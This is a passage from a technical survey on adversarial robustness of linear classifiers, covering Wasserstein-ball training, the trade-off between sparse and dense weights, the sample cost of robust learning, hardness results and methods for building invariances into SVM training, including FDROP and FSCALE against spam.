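This equality needs no condition like non-separability, because the length of the error vector can always grow at the full rate, whereas the hinge loss has a flat part where the adversary's budget has no effect. For the same reason, in regression that minimizes the sum of absolute errors, a separate budget for each example is exactly equivalent to a penalty, as *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) shows. The same paper derives the elastic net, which combines the $\ell_1$ and Euclidean penalties, from an adversary who can disturb both individual features and the whole table.

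The lasso's guarantee covers disturbances to a feature's entire column, with one limit on the total disturbance across all examples. Xu and colleagues consider features produced by a noisy processing step with a known error. A small total error in each column is plausible in that setting, but, like the shared budget for SVMs, it does not describe an attacker who alters each new input.

### Moving probability instead of examples

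Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues remove the need for non-separable data by making the adversary stronger. They treat the training set as a probability distribution with equal weight on every example, and the adversary may replace it with any distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$. This distance is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved, over all ways of turning one distribution into the other. The adversary can therefore split an example and move only a small share of its weight. Training minimizes the average loss under the worst distribution within distance $\rho$.

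In the separable example with margins 3, 1.2 and 1.5, setting $\rho=0.2$ gives the adversary a total budget of 0.6 over the three examples. Moving the whole example with margin 1.2 by 0.6 causes a loss of 0.4. If the adversary instead moves a tenth of it by 6, that tenth has a loss of 5.8, which adds 0.58 to the total. Moving a hundredth of it by 60 adds 0.598. As the fraction shrinks, the added loss approaches 0.6, the value of the penalty, because the first 0.2 of the move, which causes no loss, becomes a negligible share of the distance.

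The worst-case average loss then equals the ordinary average loss plus $\rho\|w\|_*$, on separable data as well. This holds under three conditions:

- Inputs can take any value, however extreme. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the adversary can't move a hundredth of an image by 60, and the penalty can overstate the damage.
- The adversary cannot change labels.
- The loss has a maximum slope, as the hinge and logistic losses do. If the slope is not 1, it multiplies the penalty.

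Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues regard the assumption that labels are fixed as untenable in most applications, and let the adversary flip a label using $\kappa$ of its budget. Suppose the margins are again 3, 1.2 and 0.5, with a total budget of 0.6 and $\kappa=1$. Flipping the label of the example with margin 3 raises its loss from 0 to 4, while moving an input by one unit adds at most 1. The adversary therefore flips 60 per cent of that example, and the total loss becomes 2.9, compared with 1.1 when labels are fixed. Confident predictions are now the most vulnerable, an effect that no norm penalty has. Training is still a convex problem with limits on either the labels or the range of the inputs.

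The order of the Wasserstein ball determines whether the adversary concentrates its effort or spreads it. Order 1 limits the average distance that probability moves, so the adversary can move a tiny share very far. Order 2 limits the average squared distance, which makes this no longer worthwhile. At order infinity, every bit of probability may move by at most $\varepsilon$, which is the per-example budget. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) gives a formula for small budgets that covers the whole range of orders. It uses each example's sensitivity, the rate at which its loss rises as the input moves in the worst direction. The penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the largest sensitivity in the data for order 1, and $\varepsilon$ times the average sensitivity for order infinity. With the hinge loss, an example's sensitivity is $\|w\|_*$ if its margin is below 1 and zero if it is above. The order-1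 penalty is therefore $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ if even one example has a positive loss, while the order-infinity penalty is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ times the fraction of examples that do.

Like the consistency proof, this approach offers an explanation of generalization. If the ball contains the true distribution, the true loss is at most the worst-case loss. But when there are many features, the training distribution approaches the true one very slowly. With nine features, halving the distance between them takes about a thousand times as many examples. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues avoid this by limiting the set of classifiers, which brings back the kind of assumption that the robust view was meant to replace. They also cite a result by Blanchet and others that, asymptotically, the best radius is too small for the ball to reliably contain the true distribution.

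### Can a penalty be tailored to the task?

Globerson and Roweis claim that regularization "cannot induce robustness specifically tailored to the classification task at hand". The equivalence theorems support this claim for the standard Euclidean penalty, which corresponds to the same round region of disturbances for every example, whatever the task.

The claim is too strong for penalties in general. The theorem of Xu and colleagues covers any bounded, symmetric region of disturbances, and each region gives its own penalty. An ellipsoid that is longer along noisy features penalizes their weights more heavily. The common practice of rescaling all features to equal variance before training implicitly assumes such an ellipsoid. Xu and colleagues also suggest estimating the region by splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. If only the expected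 value of the total disturbance is known, that value can serve as the strength of the penalty, without cross-validation.

Deletion is harder to express as regularization because the reduction in margin depends on the input. In the earlier example, inputs A and B both have a margin of 2, but deleting two features reduces A's margin by 1.9 and B's by only 1. If the same weights produce both margins, a penalty on the weights alone is the same for both inputs. A penalty that also depends on the data could capture the difference, but computing it requires finding each example's largest contributions, as FDROP does.

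Random perturbations are easier to turn into a penalty. *A Simple Geometric Interpretation of SVM using Stochastic Adversaries* (2012), which Globerson co-wrote, shows that a minimax problem with randomly perturbed training data is equivalent to the ordinary SVM, and gives the regularization constant a natural interpretation.

FDROP keeps the Euclidean penalty and adds the adversary to it, so its experiments test whether the adversary helps beyond a well-tuned penalty. Globerson and Roweis gave the SVM the penalty strength that worked best on held-back digit images that had also lost pixels, but its error still rose faster than FDROP's as more pixels were deleted. This is good evidence that tuning the strength of a Euclidean penalty can't replace the adversary. The SVM had only a Euclidean penalty, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a penalty of a different shape could replace the adversary,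 such as the cap on the largest weight that Dekel and colleagues use.

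## What does robustness cost, and does it favour sparse or dense weights?

Training against an adversary who can shift every feature a little corresponds to adding an $\ell_1$ penalty, which sets many weights to zero. Dekel and colleagues defend against deletion by capping the largest weight, which instead spreads weight over many features. Solving a simple model exactly shows when each choice is right and how much accuracy it loses on unaltered inputs.

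### Two classes with normal noise

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the input be $x = y\mu + z$. Here $\mu$ is a fixed vector and $z$ is independent standard normal noise, so feature $j$ averages $\mu_j$ in one class and $-\mu_j$ in the other. The margin of a linear classifier is then normally distributed with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so the robust error is

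$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Without an attack, the best weights are $w=\mu$. If the features have unequal noise, the best weight for each is its mean divided by its variance, as *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) notes.

An adversary can move every positive example by $-\delta$ and every negative one by $+\delta$, which moves the class means from $\pm\mu$ to $\pm(\mu-\delta)$. The worst choice, $\delta^*$, brings the means as close together as the budget allows. The best weights under attack are $w=\mu-\delta^*$, the ordinary optimum for the shifted classes, and their robust error is $\Phi(-\|\mu-\delta^*\|_2)$. No classifier, linear or not, can do better, because even this simple attack makes the classes overlap that much.

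The norm determines the shape of the solution:

- Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the adversary moves every entry of $\mu$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and stops at zero. The best weights are $\mu$ with each entry shrunk by $\varepsilon$, and a feature whose mean is smaller than $\varepsilon$ gets no weight.
- Under a Euclidean attack, the adversary moves $\mu$ straight towards the origin. The direction of the best weights does not change, so robustness costs no accuracy.
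- Under an $\ell_1$ attack, the adversary spends its budget on the largest entries. The best weights are $\mu$ with those entries cut down to a common cap.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Suppose the first feature has a mean of 1 and a hundred others have a mean of 0.2 each. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error uses them all and misclassifies 1.3 per cent of inputs. If an adversary can shift every feature by 0.3, the mean of each weak feature can be pushed from 0.2 to -0.1. The classifier's mean margin then falls from 5 to $5-0.3\times21=-1.3$, and its robust error is 72 per cent. The best robust weights keep only the first feature.

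| Attack | Dense weights ($w=\mu$) | Sparse weights (first feature only) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3% | 16% |
| each feature shifted by up to 0.3 | 72% | 24% |
| Euclidean length up to 0.3 | 2.6% | 24% |
| total movement up to 0.3 | 1.8% | 24% |
| first feature deleted | 2.3% | 50% |

The sparse classifier is the best possible against the $\ell_\infty$ adversary and much worse than the dense one in every other row. It does no better than chance when the first feature is deleted, while the dense classifier still has a mean margin of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The choice of weights therefore depends on the uncertainty set, with sparse weights making sense if an adversary can change every feature but only slightly, and dense weights if it can reach only a few features.

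The attacks in the table differ in strength even though their budgets are equal. Shifting 101 features by 0.3 each moves a point a Euclidean distance of 3.0, and the mean of each class lies only 2.24 from the dense classifier's boundary. A Euclidean adversary with a budget of 3.0 would defeat every classifier. So would an adversary who could delete the first feature and shift the rest by 0.3, because the weak features are useless under that shift.

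The accuracy lost in exchange for robustness also depends on how $\varepsilon$ compares with the feature means. The next table gives the errors of the best robust weights for several $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

| $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary error, robust weights | Robust error, robust weights | Robust error, $w=\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.15 | 3.0% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 24% | 72% |

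Protecting against small shifts raises the ordinary error only slightly, but it also adds little robustness. As $\varepsilon$ grows further, the ordinary error rises steeply until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.2, where the classifier stops using the weak features.

This trade-off arises because the features differ in strength. If all the means were equal, shrinking them by the same amount would leave the weights proportional to $\mu$, and the robust classifier would also be the most accurate. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, reach a related conclusion for classifiers trained on data. They derive exact formulas for the limit in which the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed ratio, with features in blocks of different types. In their model, having several types is crucial to how adversarial training performs.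 They also find that defending the non-robust features during training helps, and that protecting all features uniformly is an effective defense.

### How much more data does robust learning need?

So far we have assumed that $\mu$ is known. A learner has to estimate it, and estimation errors matter much more under attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies the same model with noise that is substantial but weak enough for a single training example to give good ordinary accuracy. It shows that good accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks takes significantly more examples. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), it takes at least on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples for $d$ features.

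A classifier trained on very few examples can be accurate on clean inputs and still fail on almost every attacked one. Suppose there are 10,000 features with means of $+1$ or $-1$ and noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the weights are the average of $y\,x$ over the training examples. With one example, each weight is its true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. On new inputs the errors in the weights mostly cancel, and the classifier errs on well under 0.1 per cent of them. An adversary who can shift each feature by 0.5 moves every feature against the sign of its weight, so nothing cancels. The absolute weights sum to about 40,700, so the attack lowers the margin by about 20,300. The mean margin is only about 10,000, so the classifier misclassifies almost every attacked input. The robust error is still about 70 per cent with four examples and falls to about 1 per cent with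 nine.

Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so $n$ has to grow with the noise variance. One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy as long as that variance grows no faster than $\sqrt d$, and this limit gives the $\sqrt d$ in the theorem.

For linear classifiers in general, the theory seems to suggest the opposite. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, cite a proof that robust learning under norm-bounded attacks needs no more examples than the standard guarantee for ordinary learning, which grows in proportion to $d$. The two results are compatible because the standard guarantee covers the hardest distributions, for which ordinary learning already needs about $d$ examples. Ordinary learning is easier in the normal model, and the adversary removes much of that advantage.

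Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels, and a larger value allows a larger gap between training and test error. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) prove that this complexity is never smaller under $\ell_\infty$ attacks than without attacks, and that under attack it must depend on the number of features unless the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights is bounded. This is because the adversary's term is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 can have an $\ell_1$ norm as large as $\sqrt d$, or 100 in the example above. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis of linear models to attacks measured in any $\ell_p$ norm.

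Yin and colleagues suggest $\ell_1$ constraints to improve robust accuracy on new data. This is good advice against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but not against deletion, because $\ell_1$ constraints favour sparse weights.

### Predicting numbers instead of classes

In linear regression, even a Euclidean adversary imposes a cost. The size of the weights has no effect on a class prediction, but it does affect a predicted number. The adversary widens every prediction error by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so training minimizes the average of

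$$\bigl(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr)^2 .$$

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) gives the exact trade-off between error with and without an attack for normally distributed inputs. Suppose the true weights have length 2, the features and the noise have variance 1, and the adversary can move each input by 0.5. The true weights have a mean squared error of 1 without an attack and 3.60 under attack. Shrinking them by a quarter raises the error without an attack to 1.25 and lowers the error under attack to 3.15, which is close to the lowest possible value.

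This shrinkage resembles an ordinary penalty, and *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) confirms that the solutions are similar in some settings. It also shows that the designer can set the attack radius without knowing how noisy the data are. Multiplying out the square gives a cross term of $2\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ times the average absolute error, so noisier data automatically strengthen the penalty, whereas in the lasso the designer has to adjust its strength to the noise. The square-root lasso, which minimizes the unsquared length of the error vector plus an $\ell_1$ penalty, also avoids this adjustment, but adversarial training does so while still minimizing a sum of squares.

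With more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that adversarial training gives the one with the smallest norm when $\varepsilon$ is small. For a perfect fit, the adversarial loss is just $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$. Allowing small errors to shrink the weights raises this loss in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and lowers it in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so the loss increases overall when $\varepsilon$ is small.

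The 2022 paper also calls the optimization "still quite inefficient", although it is convex, and asks for solvers as specialized as those for the lasso. Ribeiro and colleagues later supplied them. For regression, they replace the problem with a series of ridge regressions, which are least-squares problems with a squared Euclidean penalty and have a direct solution. Their reformulation adds extra variables, and the following identity shows how these can help:

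$$(a+b)^2=\min_{0<\eta<1}\ \frac{a^2}{\eta}+\frac{b^2}{1-\eta}.$$

Let $a$ be an example's absolute error and $b$ the adversary's term. For fixed weights, the best $\eta$ for each example is $a/(a+b)$. With $a=3$ and $b=1$, this gives $\eta=0.75$, where the two terms, $a^2/\eta$ and $b^2/(1-\eta)$, are 12 and 4. For a Euclidean adversary and fixed values of $\eta$, the objective is a weighted ridge regression, so the solver can alternate between updating $\eta$ and solving for the weights.

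### Unlimited changes to a few features

No linear classifier, sparse or dense, withstands an adversary who can set a few features to any value. Delgosha and colleagues analyze their truncating classifier against this adversary in the same normal model. They describe their study as the first comprehensive one of such attacks in this model, since earlier work on it had concentrated on norm-bounded attacks.

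Truncation works well in the example when the adversary may set one feature to any value. The classifier drops the strong feature, gives the hundred weak ones equal weight, and discards the largest and smallest values before adding the rest. It errs on about 2.3 per cent of unaltered inputs. The adversary does the most damage by replacing the largest helpful value with a huge harmful one. The classifier then discards the replacement and the second-largest helpful value. The sum therefore loses the two largest helpful values, and the robust error is only about 6 per cent. Like the methods for deleted features, truncation depends on redundancy.

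*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* combines truncation with adversarial training. It proves that, for independent features, the gap between the method's robust error and the lowest possible robust error vanishes asymptotically.

### When some labels are wrong

Minimax training with the hinge loss is a convex problem, but its solution may not have the lowest robust error. Theorists therefore study how hard it is to find a linear classifier, or halfspace, whose robust error is close to the lowest possible. A halfspace classifies an input correctly under every attack of size $\varepsilon$ exactly when the input's margin exceeds $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so the task is to find weights with dual norm 1 that give as many inputs as possible a margin above $\varepsilon$.

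If some linear classifier withstands every attack on the training data, an algorithm can find one efficiently for almost any uncertainty set. Montasser and colleagues use the ellipsoid method, which keeps a region of candidate weights and tests its center. If a permitted change to some example causes an error, the method uses the altered example to discard part of the region and searches the rest. It needs only an efficient procedure that reports whether a point belongs to the uncertainty set and, if not, returns a plane separating the two. The set doesn't have to be convex, because weights that classify two altered inputs correctly also classify every mixture of them correctly. They also prove that even computing the robust error on one example requires an approximate version of this procedure.

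Randomly flipped labels are also manageable. If each label is wrong with the same probability $q$, below one half, the hinge loss penalizes good classifiers for large margins. Suppose the loss is scaled to reach zero at a margin of $\varepsilon$, and $q=0.1$. An input with a true margin of $10\varepsilon$ then has a loss of 0 when its label is right and 11 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.1. An input with a margin of $\varepsilon$ has an average loss of only 0.2. Montasser and colleagues change the slopes so that the loss keeps falling gently beyond $\varepsilon$. With slopes in the ratio 9 to 1, both inputs have an average loss of 0.18. For any $\ell_p$ norm, minimizing this convex loss takes polynomial time and gives a classifier whose error under slightly weaker attacks is close to $q$.

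Arbitrarily wrong labels are much harder to handle. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) relaxes the goal in two ways. The classifier only has to withstand attacks slightly smaller than $\varepsilon$, and its error may exceed the optimum by a small constant factor. The algorithm uses a learner that, like the Perceptron, updates its weights after each mistake and makes at most $M$ mistakes on correctly labeled data. It repeatedly gives this learner a random example that the current weights misclassify. As long as the error is too high, a fair share of those examples have correct labels, so there is a small chance that all the examples it picks are correctly labeled. Running the whole procedure enough times makes success likely.

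With inputs scaled to norm at most 1, the running time is $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial for Euclidean attacks and about $d^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Both are polynomial in $d$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$, but hardly practical. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and attacks 10 per cent weaker than the target, $M$ is on the order of 10,000 or more, and the number of repetitions is exponential in $M$.

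### Which hardness results still have support?

According to several theorems, these running times were close to the best possible for learners that must output a linear classifier. Some of these theorems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is deterministic, so the randomized version of the hypothesis fails as well. Gap-ETH, a stronger hypothesis that even an approximate version of 3-SAT takes exponential time, also fails.

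The table lists the results proved in the 2020 paper for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) for Euclidean attacks. The Euclidean results are stronger in one respect, because they apply even if the learner's error on unaltered inputs only has to match the best robust error.

| Attack | What the theorem rules out | Assumption | Assumption now |
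|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, no reduction in attack size | any constant factor in polynomial time | NP is not contained in RP | stands |
| $\ell_\infty$, slightly weaker attacks | factor 1.5 in time $f(1/\varepsilon)\,d^{\,o(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ | Gap-ETH | refuted |
| Euclidean | any constant factor in time well below $2^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ | randomized ETH | refuted |
| Euclidean | the exact optimum in time $f(1/\varepsilon)$ times a polynomial | W[1] is not in randomized FPT | stands |
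| Euclidean | any constant factor in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ | NP ≠ RP | stands |

RP is the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve, so the assumptions about NP are closely related to P ≠ NP. The assumption about W[1] implies that no algorithm finds $k$ mutually connected nodes in a network in time $f(k)$ times a fixed polynomial. ETH would have implied this too, so there is now one less argument for the assumption about W[1].

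Polynomial-time learning with arbitrarily wrong labels therefore still looks impossible when $\varepsilon$ can be small, but there is much less evidence about how fast the running time must grow. The 2020 paper relied on Gap-ETH to conclude that $\ell_\infty$ attacks are provably harder to handle than Euclidean ones, so that question is open again.

Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that a theorem's conclusion can still be true when an assumption behind it, such as ETH, is false. The refutation does not provide a faster learner, and a slightly weaker assumption would be enough for the Euclidean bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a learner with running time $2^{(1/\varepsilon)^{1.99}}$ times a polynomial would solve the approximate version of 3-SAT in time about $2^{n^{0.995}}$. OpenAI's algorithm takes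 about $2^{n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}$, which is asymptotically much slower, so such a learner would also improve on the new 3-SAT algorithms.

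## How can known invariances be built into training?

The uncertainty sets so far contain small changes to many features or large changes to a few. Many harmless changes fit neither description. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel can turn many pixels from black to white, yet the digit stays the same. A change that should leave the label unchanged is called an invariance transformation.

In *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Image Classification*, Fawzi, Samulowitz and colleagues use the task of telling a vertical line from a horizontal one to show how badly a linear classifier can handle such changes. Suppose the images are 9 by 9 pixels, both training lines pass through the center, and the classifier adds up the pixels on the vertical line and subtracts those on the horizontal one. The vertical line scores 9 − 1 = 8, because the center pixel lies on both lines. It still scores 7 if it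 moves up by one pixel, but if it moves sideways by one pixel, it scores −1 and the classifier labels it horizontal.

A norm ball doesn't help here. The shifted line differs from the original in 18 pixels, while the horizontal line from the other class differs in only 16, so any Euclidean ball around the original that contains the shifted line also contains the horizontal one. The designer therefore has to describe the allowed transformations directly.

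### Adding transformed copies

The simplest way is to add transformed copies of the training examples, called virtual examples. This works with any learning method, but it makes the training set many times larger. *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines* (Burges and Schölkopf, 1996) limits this growth by copying only the support vectors, which are the training examples with a margin of 1 or less. Removing all the other examples would leave the trained SVM unchanged. The procedure trains an SVM, transforms its support vectors and trains a second SVM on the result.

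Burges and Schölkopf trained an SVM on MNIST, shifted its support vectors by one pixel in each of four directions, and used the shifted copies to train a second SVM. The test error fell from 1.4 to 1.0 per cent, but training took twice as long. The ten classifiers, one per digit, had 19,523 support vectors before and 44,444 afterward, which slowed classification because a kernel SVM compares each new image with every support vector. They then approximated the second SVM with a fiftieth as many vectors. The approximation was 22 times faster than the original SVM and had an error of 1.1 per cent.

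The weakness of this shortcut is that it selects which images to copy by their margins under the first SVM. An image with a margin of 1.3 is not copied, even if a shift would lower its margin to −0.5.

A penalty can replace transformed copies of the training images. If $t_i$ is the direction in which image $i$ starts to move as it rotates, the score of a linear classifier with weight vector $w$ changes at the rate $w\cdot t_i$, and training can penalize the squares of these rates. In *Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines*, Chapelle and Schölkopf (2001) built invariances into nonlinear kernels and reported better results than with virtual support vectors on a digit recognition task.

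### Margins along a whole path

As an image rotates through an angle $\theta$, it traces a curve in the space of pixel values. Graepel and Herbrich, in *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines*, require a margin of at least 1 along the whole curve instead of at a few copies. They approximate the curve by a polynomial, for example

$$x(\theta)\approx x_0+\theta x_1+\theta^2x_2 .$$

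The margin of a linear classifier is then a quadratic $a+b\theta+c\theta^2$, with $a=y\,w\cdot x_0$, $b=y\,w\cdot x_1$ and $c=y\,w\cdot x_2$. It is at least 1 for every $\theta$ exactly when

$$\begin{pmatrix}a-1 & b/2\\ b/2 & c\end{pmatrix}\ \text{is positive semidefinite,}$$

which means that $a\ge1$, $c\ge0$ and $4(a-1)c\ge b^2$. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, for instance, $c$ must be at least 0.25. If it is 0.2, the margin falls to 0.75 at $\theta=-2.5$. The entries of the matrix are linear in the weights, so the constraint is convex, and one small matrix per example replaces infinitely many copies. Polynomials of higher degree need larger matrices and lead to a semidefinite program, a more general class of convex problem than the second-order cone programs above.

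Requiring the margin at every angle is too strict, because the approximation holds only near $\theta=0$ and a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. Graepel and Herbrich therefore restrict $\theta$ to an interval, which doubles the degree of the polynomial. The trained weights are a sum of images at the angles where the margin is smallest. The solver finds these angles, and the images need not be in the training set.

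The experiments used 16 by 16 pixel digits from the USPS collection, with 50 training sets of only 20 images for each of the 45 pairs of digits. One class was rotated by −10 degrees and the other by +10 degrees. The method clearly beat the ordinary SVM, but for this single small rotation, training on the whole path of rotated images was only slightly better than using virtual support vectors with copies rotated by 10 degrees each way.

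The path method should help more when several transformations act together, because its matrices grow linearly with the number of transformation parameters, whereas a grid with five values for each of six parameters needs 15,625 copies of every image. With several parameters, however, the matrix condition can be stricter than necessary. The method is also harder to use with kernels, because computing the kernel entries exactly for a quadratic path takes on the order of $n^4$ operations for $n$ pixels, or about 4 billion for these small images.

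### One loss for any set of transformations

In 2007, Teo, Globerson and colleagues, in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, removed the requirement that the transformations follow a convenient formula. Let $f(x,y)$ be the score the classifier gives label $y$, so that it predicts the label with the highest score, and let $S$ be the set of permitted transformations. The loss is

$$\ell(x,y,f)=\max_{y',\,s\in S}\ \Gamma(y,y')\bigl(f(s(x),y')-f(s(x),y)\bigr)+\Delta(y,y',s).$$

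The adversary picks a transformation $s$ and a rival label $y'$. The first term is the rival's score minus the correct label's score on the transformed input, multiplied by a nonnegative weight $\Gamma$. The second term, $\Delta$, is the penalty for predicting $y'$ after the transformation $s$. With two classes, $\Gamma=1$, a penalty of 1 for any mistake and $f(x,y)=\tfrac12\,y\,w\cdot x$, the loss becomes the worst-case hinge loss, $\max_s\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot s(x))$.

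As in minimax training, the loss is convex because, for a fixed rival and transformation, the expression is linear in $f$ apart from a constant. Convexity doesn't depend on the form of $s$, which can be a jump from one spelling to another and can depend on the label. For example, reflecting a digit is harmless for 0 and 8 but not for 2. The designer must still keep the transformations local, because one substitution and one insertion turn "Viagra" into "diagram".

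The loss is also never smaller than the cost of the worst mistake the adversary can cause. The second term is that cost, and the first is zero or positive because the predicted label scores at least as high as the correct one under the transformation that causes the mistake.

Because $\Delta$ depends on $s$, the designer can set a smaller penalty for mistakes on extreme transformations, such as a photograph so overexposed that it is almost impossible to label. Suppose a slightly overexposed photo has a margin of 0.8 and a severely overexposed one a margin of 0.2. If $\Delta = 1$ for both, the losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and training concentrates on the severe case. Lowering $\Delta$ to 0.3 for the severe case reduces its loss to 0.1, so training concentrates on the mild case instead.

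The discount only lowers the margin required of the severe case from 1 to 0.3. Below that, the loss still rises as fast as the margin falls, so at a margin of −0.5 the severe case has a loss of 0.8 and dominates again. Keeping the loss small for such errors would also require a smaller $\Gamma$ for extreme transformations, but in this formula $\Gamma$ depends only on the labels. Teo and colleagues used the same penalty for every mistake in their experiments, so they did not test the discount.

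### Training with nothing but a search procedure

The user only needs to supply a procedure that takes an example and the current classifier and returns the most damaging transformation and rival label. Two standard algorithms can then train the classifier.

One algorithm keeps a short list of transformations and rival labels for each example. It searches for the transformation and rival label that give each example the highest loss. If that loss exceeds the largest loss on the example's list by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the algorithm adds the new case and solves the SVM problem again using only the listed cases. It stops when a full pass through the examples adds nothing. The number of steps grows at most like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and Teo and colleagues state that a finer analysis improves this to $1/\varepsilon$. The algorithm can handle an infinite set of transformations because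 the lists stay finite.

The other algorithm takes stochastic gradient steps. For a linear classifier with two classes, it picks an example at step $t$, finds the worst transformation $s^*$ and, if the margin there is below 1, updates

$$w\leftarrow\Bigl(1-\frac1t\Bigr)w+\frac{1}{\lambda t}\,y\,s^*(x),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$. If the margin is at least 1, it only shrinks the weights. It also scales the weights back whenever their length exceeds $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$. The optimum can't lie outside this limit, because zero weights already achieve an objective of 1 and longer weights would have a penalty above 1. After $T$ steps, the guaranteed error is of order $\log T/T$.

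The procedure can try every transformation in a list of 20, but searching a continuous range for the worst one is generally nonconvex when the boundary is curved. If the search misses the worst case, training underestimates the loss and the guarantee fails.

Training on the most damaging transformation can help even when the search for it is only approximate. Fawzi and colleagues trained neural networks on images altered by small affine transformations, such as shifts, rotations and shears, and searched for the worst one by solving a series of small linear programs. With 5,000 MNIST training images, the test error was 1.84 per cent without transformations, 1.58 per cent with random ones and 1.03 per cent with the worst ones found.

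### Earlier methods as special cases

Several earlier methods fit the same loss once the designer picks the set $S$.

| Method | Permitted changes | How to find the worst one |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual examples | a finite list | try each |
| Ellipsoids for uncertain inputs | every point of an ellipsoid | a formula |
| Graepel and Herbrich | a segment of a polynomial path | minimize a polynomial in one variable |
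| FDROP | deletion of $K$ features | pick the $K$ largest contributions |

Training on virtual examples matches the worst-case loss least closely. If three copies of an image have margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, their hinge losses are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Ordinary training on the copies adds these to get 1.4, whereas the worst-case loss counts only the largest, 0.8. Teo and colleagues note that it is unclear what objective the virtual support vector method optimizes. Their own method has a stated objective and generates the support vectors it needs during training.

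For the other three, the new algorithms replace a cone, semidefinite or quadratic program that grows quickly with the data. Teo and colleagues expected their approach to be considerably faster than semidefinite solvers but reported no timings.

### Shrinking and inflating features

Teo and colleagues designed FSCALE, a generalization of FDROP, for spam. The adversary may multiply up to $K$ features by factors between $l$ and $u$, where $l\le1\le u$. Since the margin is linear in each factor, only the two extremes matter. Multiplying a feature with contribution $c$ by $l$ lowers the margin by $c\,(1-l)$, and multiplying it by $u$ lowers it by $-c\,(u-1)$. The adversary therefore shrinks features with positive $c$ and inflates those with negative $c$.

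Take input A from the deletion example, with contributions 1.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, and let $l=0.5$, $u=8$ and $K=2$.

| Contribution | Margin lost if halved | Margin lost if multiplied by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | −10.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | −2.1 |
| −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.4 |

The adversary first inflates the last feature, which lowers the margin by 1.4, and then halves the largest, which lowers it by another 0.75. The margin falls from 2.0 to −0.15, so the input is misclassified, whereas deleting two features would have left a margin of 0.1. Input B has four contributions of 0.5 and no harmful feature to inflate, and halving two of its features leaves a margin of 1.5.

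The procedure sorts the contributions, which takes $O(d\log d)$ time for $d$ features. The most damaging remaining change is then always at one end of the sorted list, so the procedure can compare the two ends, pick the more damaging one and repeat this $K$ times without examining all pairs of features. Setting $l=0$ and $u=1$ gives FDROP with at most $K$ deletions, because multiplying a feature by 1 leaves it unchanged.

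FDROP guards against relying on a few helpful words. Because FSCALE can also inflate word counts, it guards against words that point to the wrong class too, such as an innocent word in a spam message whose count the spammer could multiply by eight. But multiplying a count of zero leaves it at zero, so FSCALE doesn't cover adding innocent words that weren't already in the message. Dalvi and colleagues simulated that attack, and Teo and colleagues motivate FSCALE partly by spammers who insert common words.

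### Results on digits and spam

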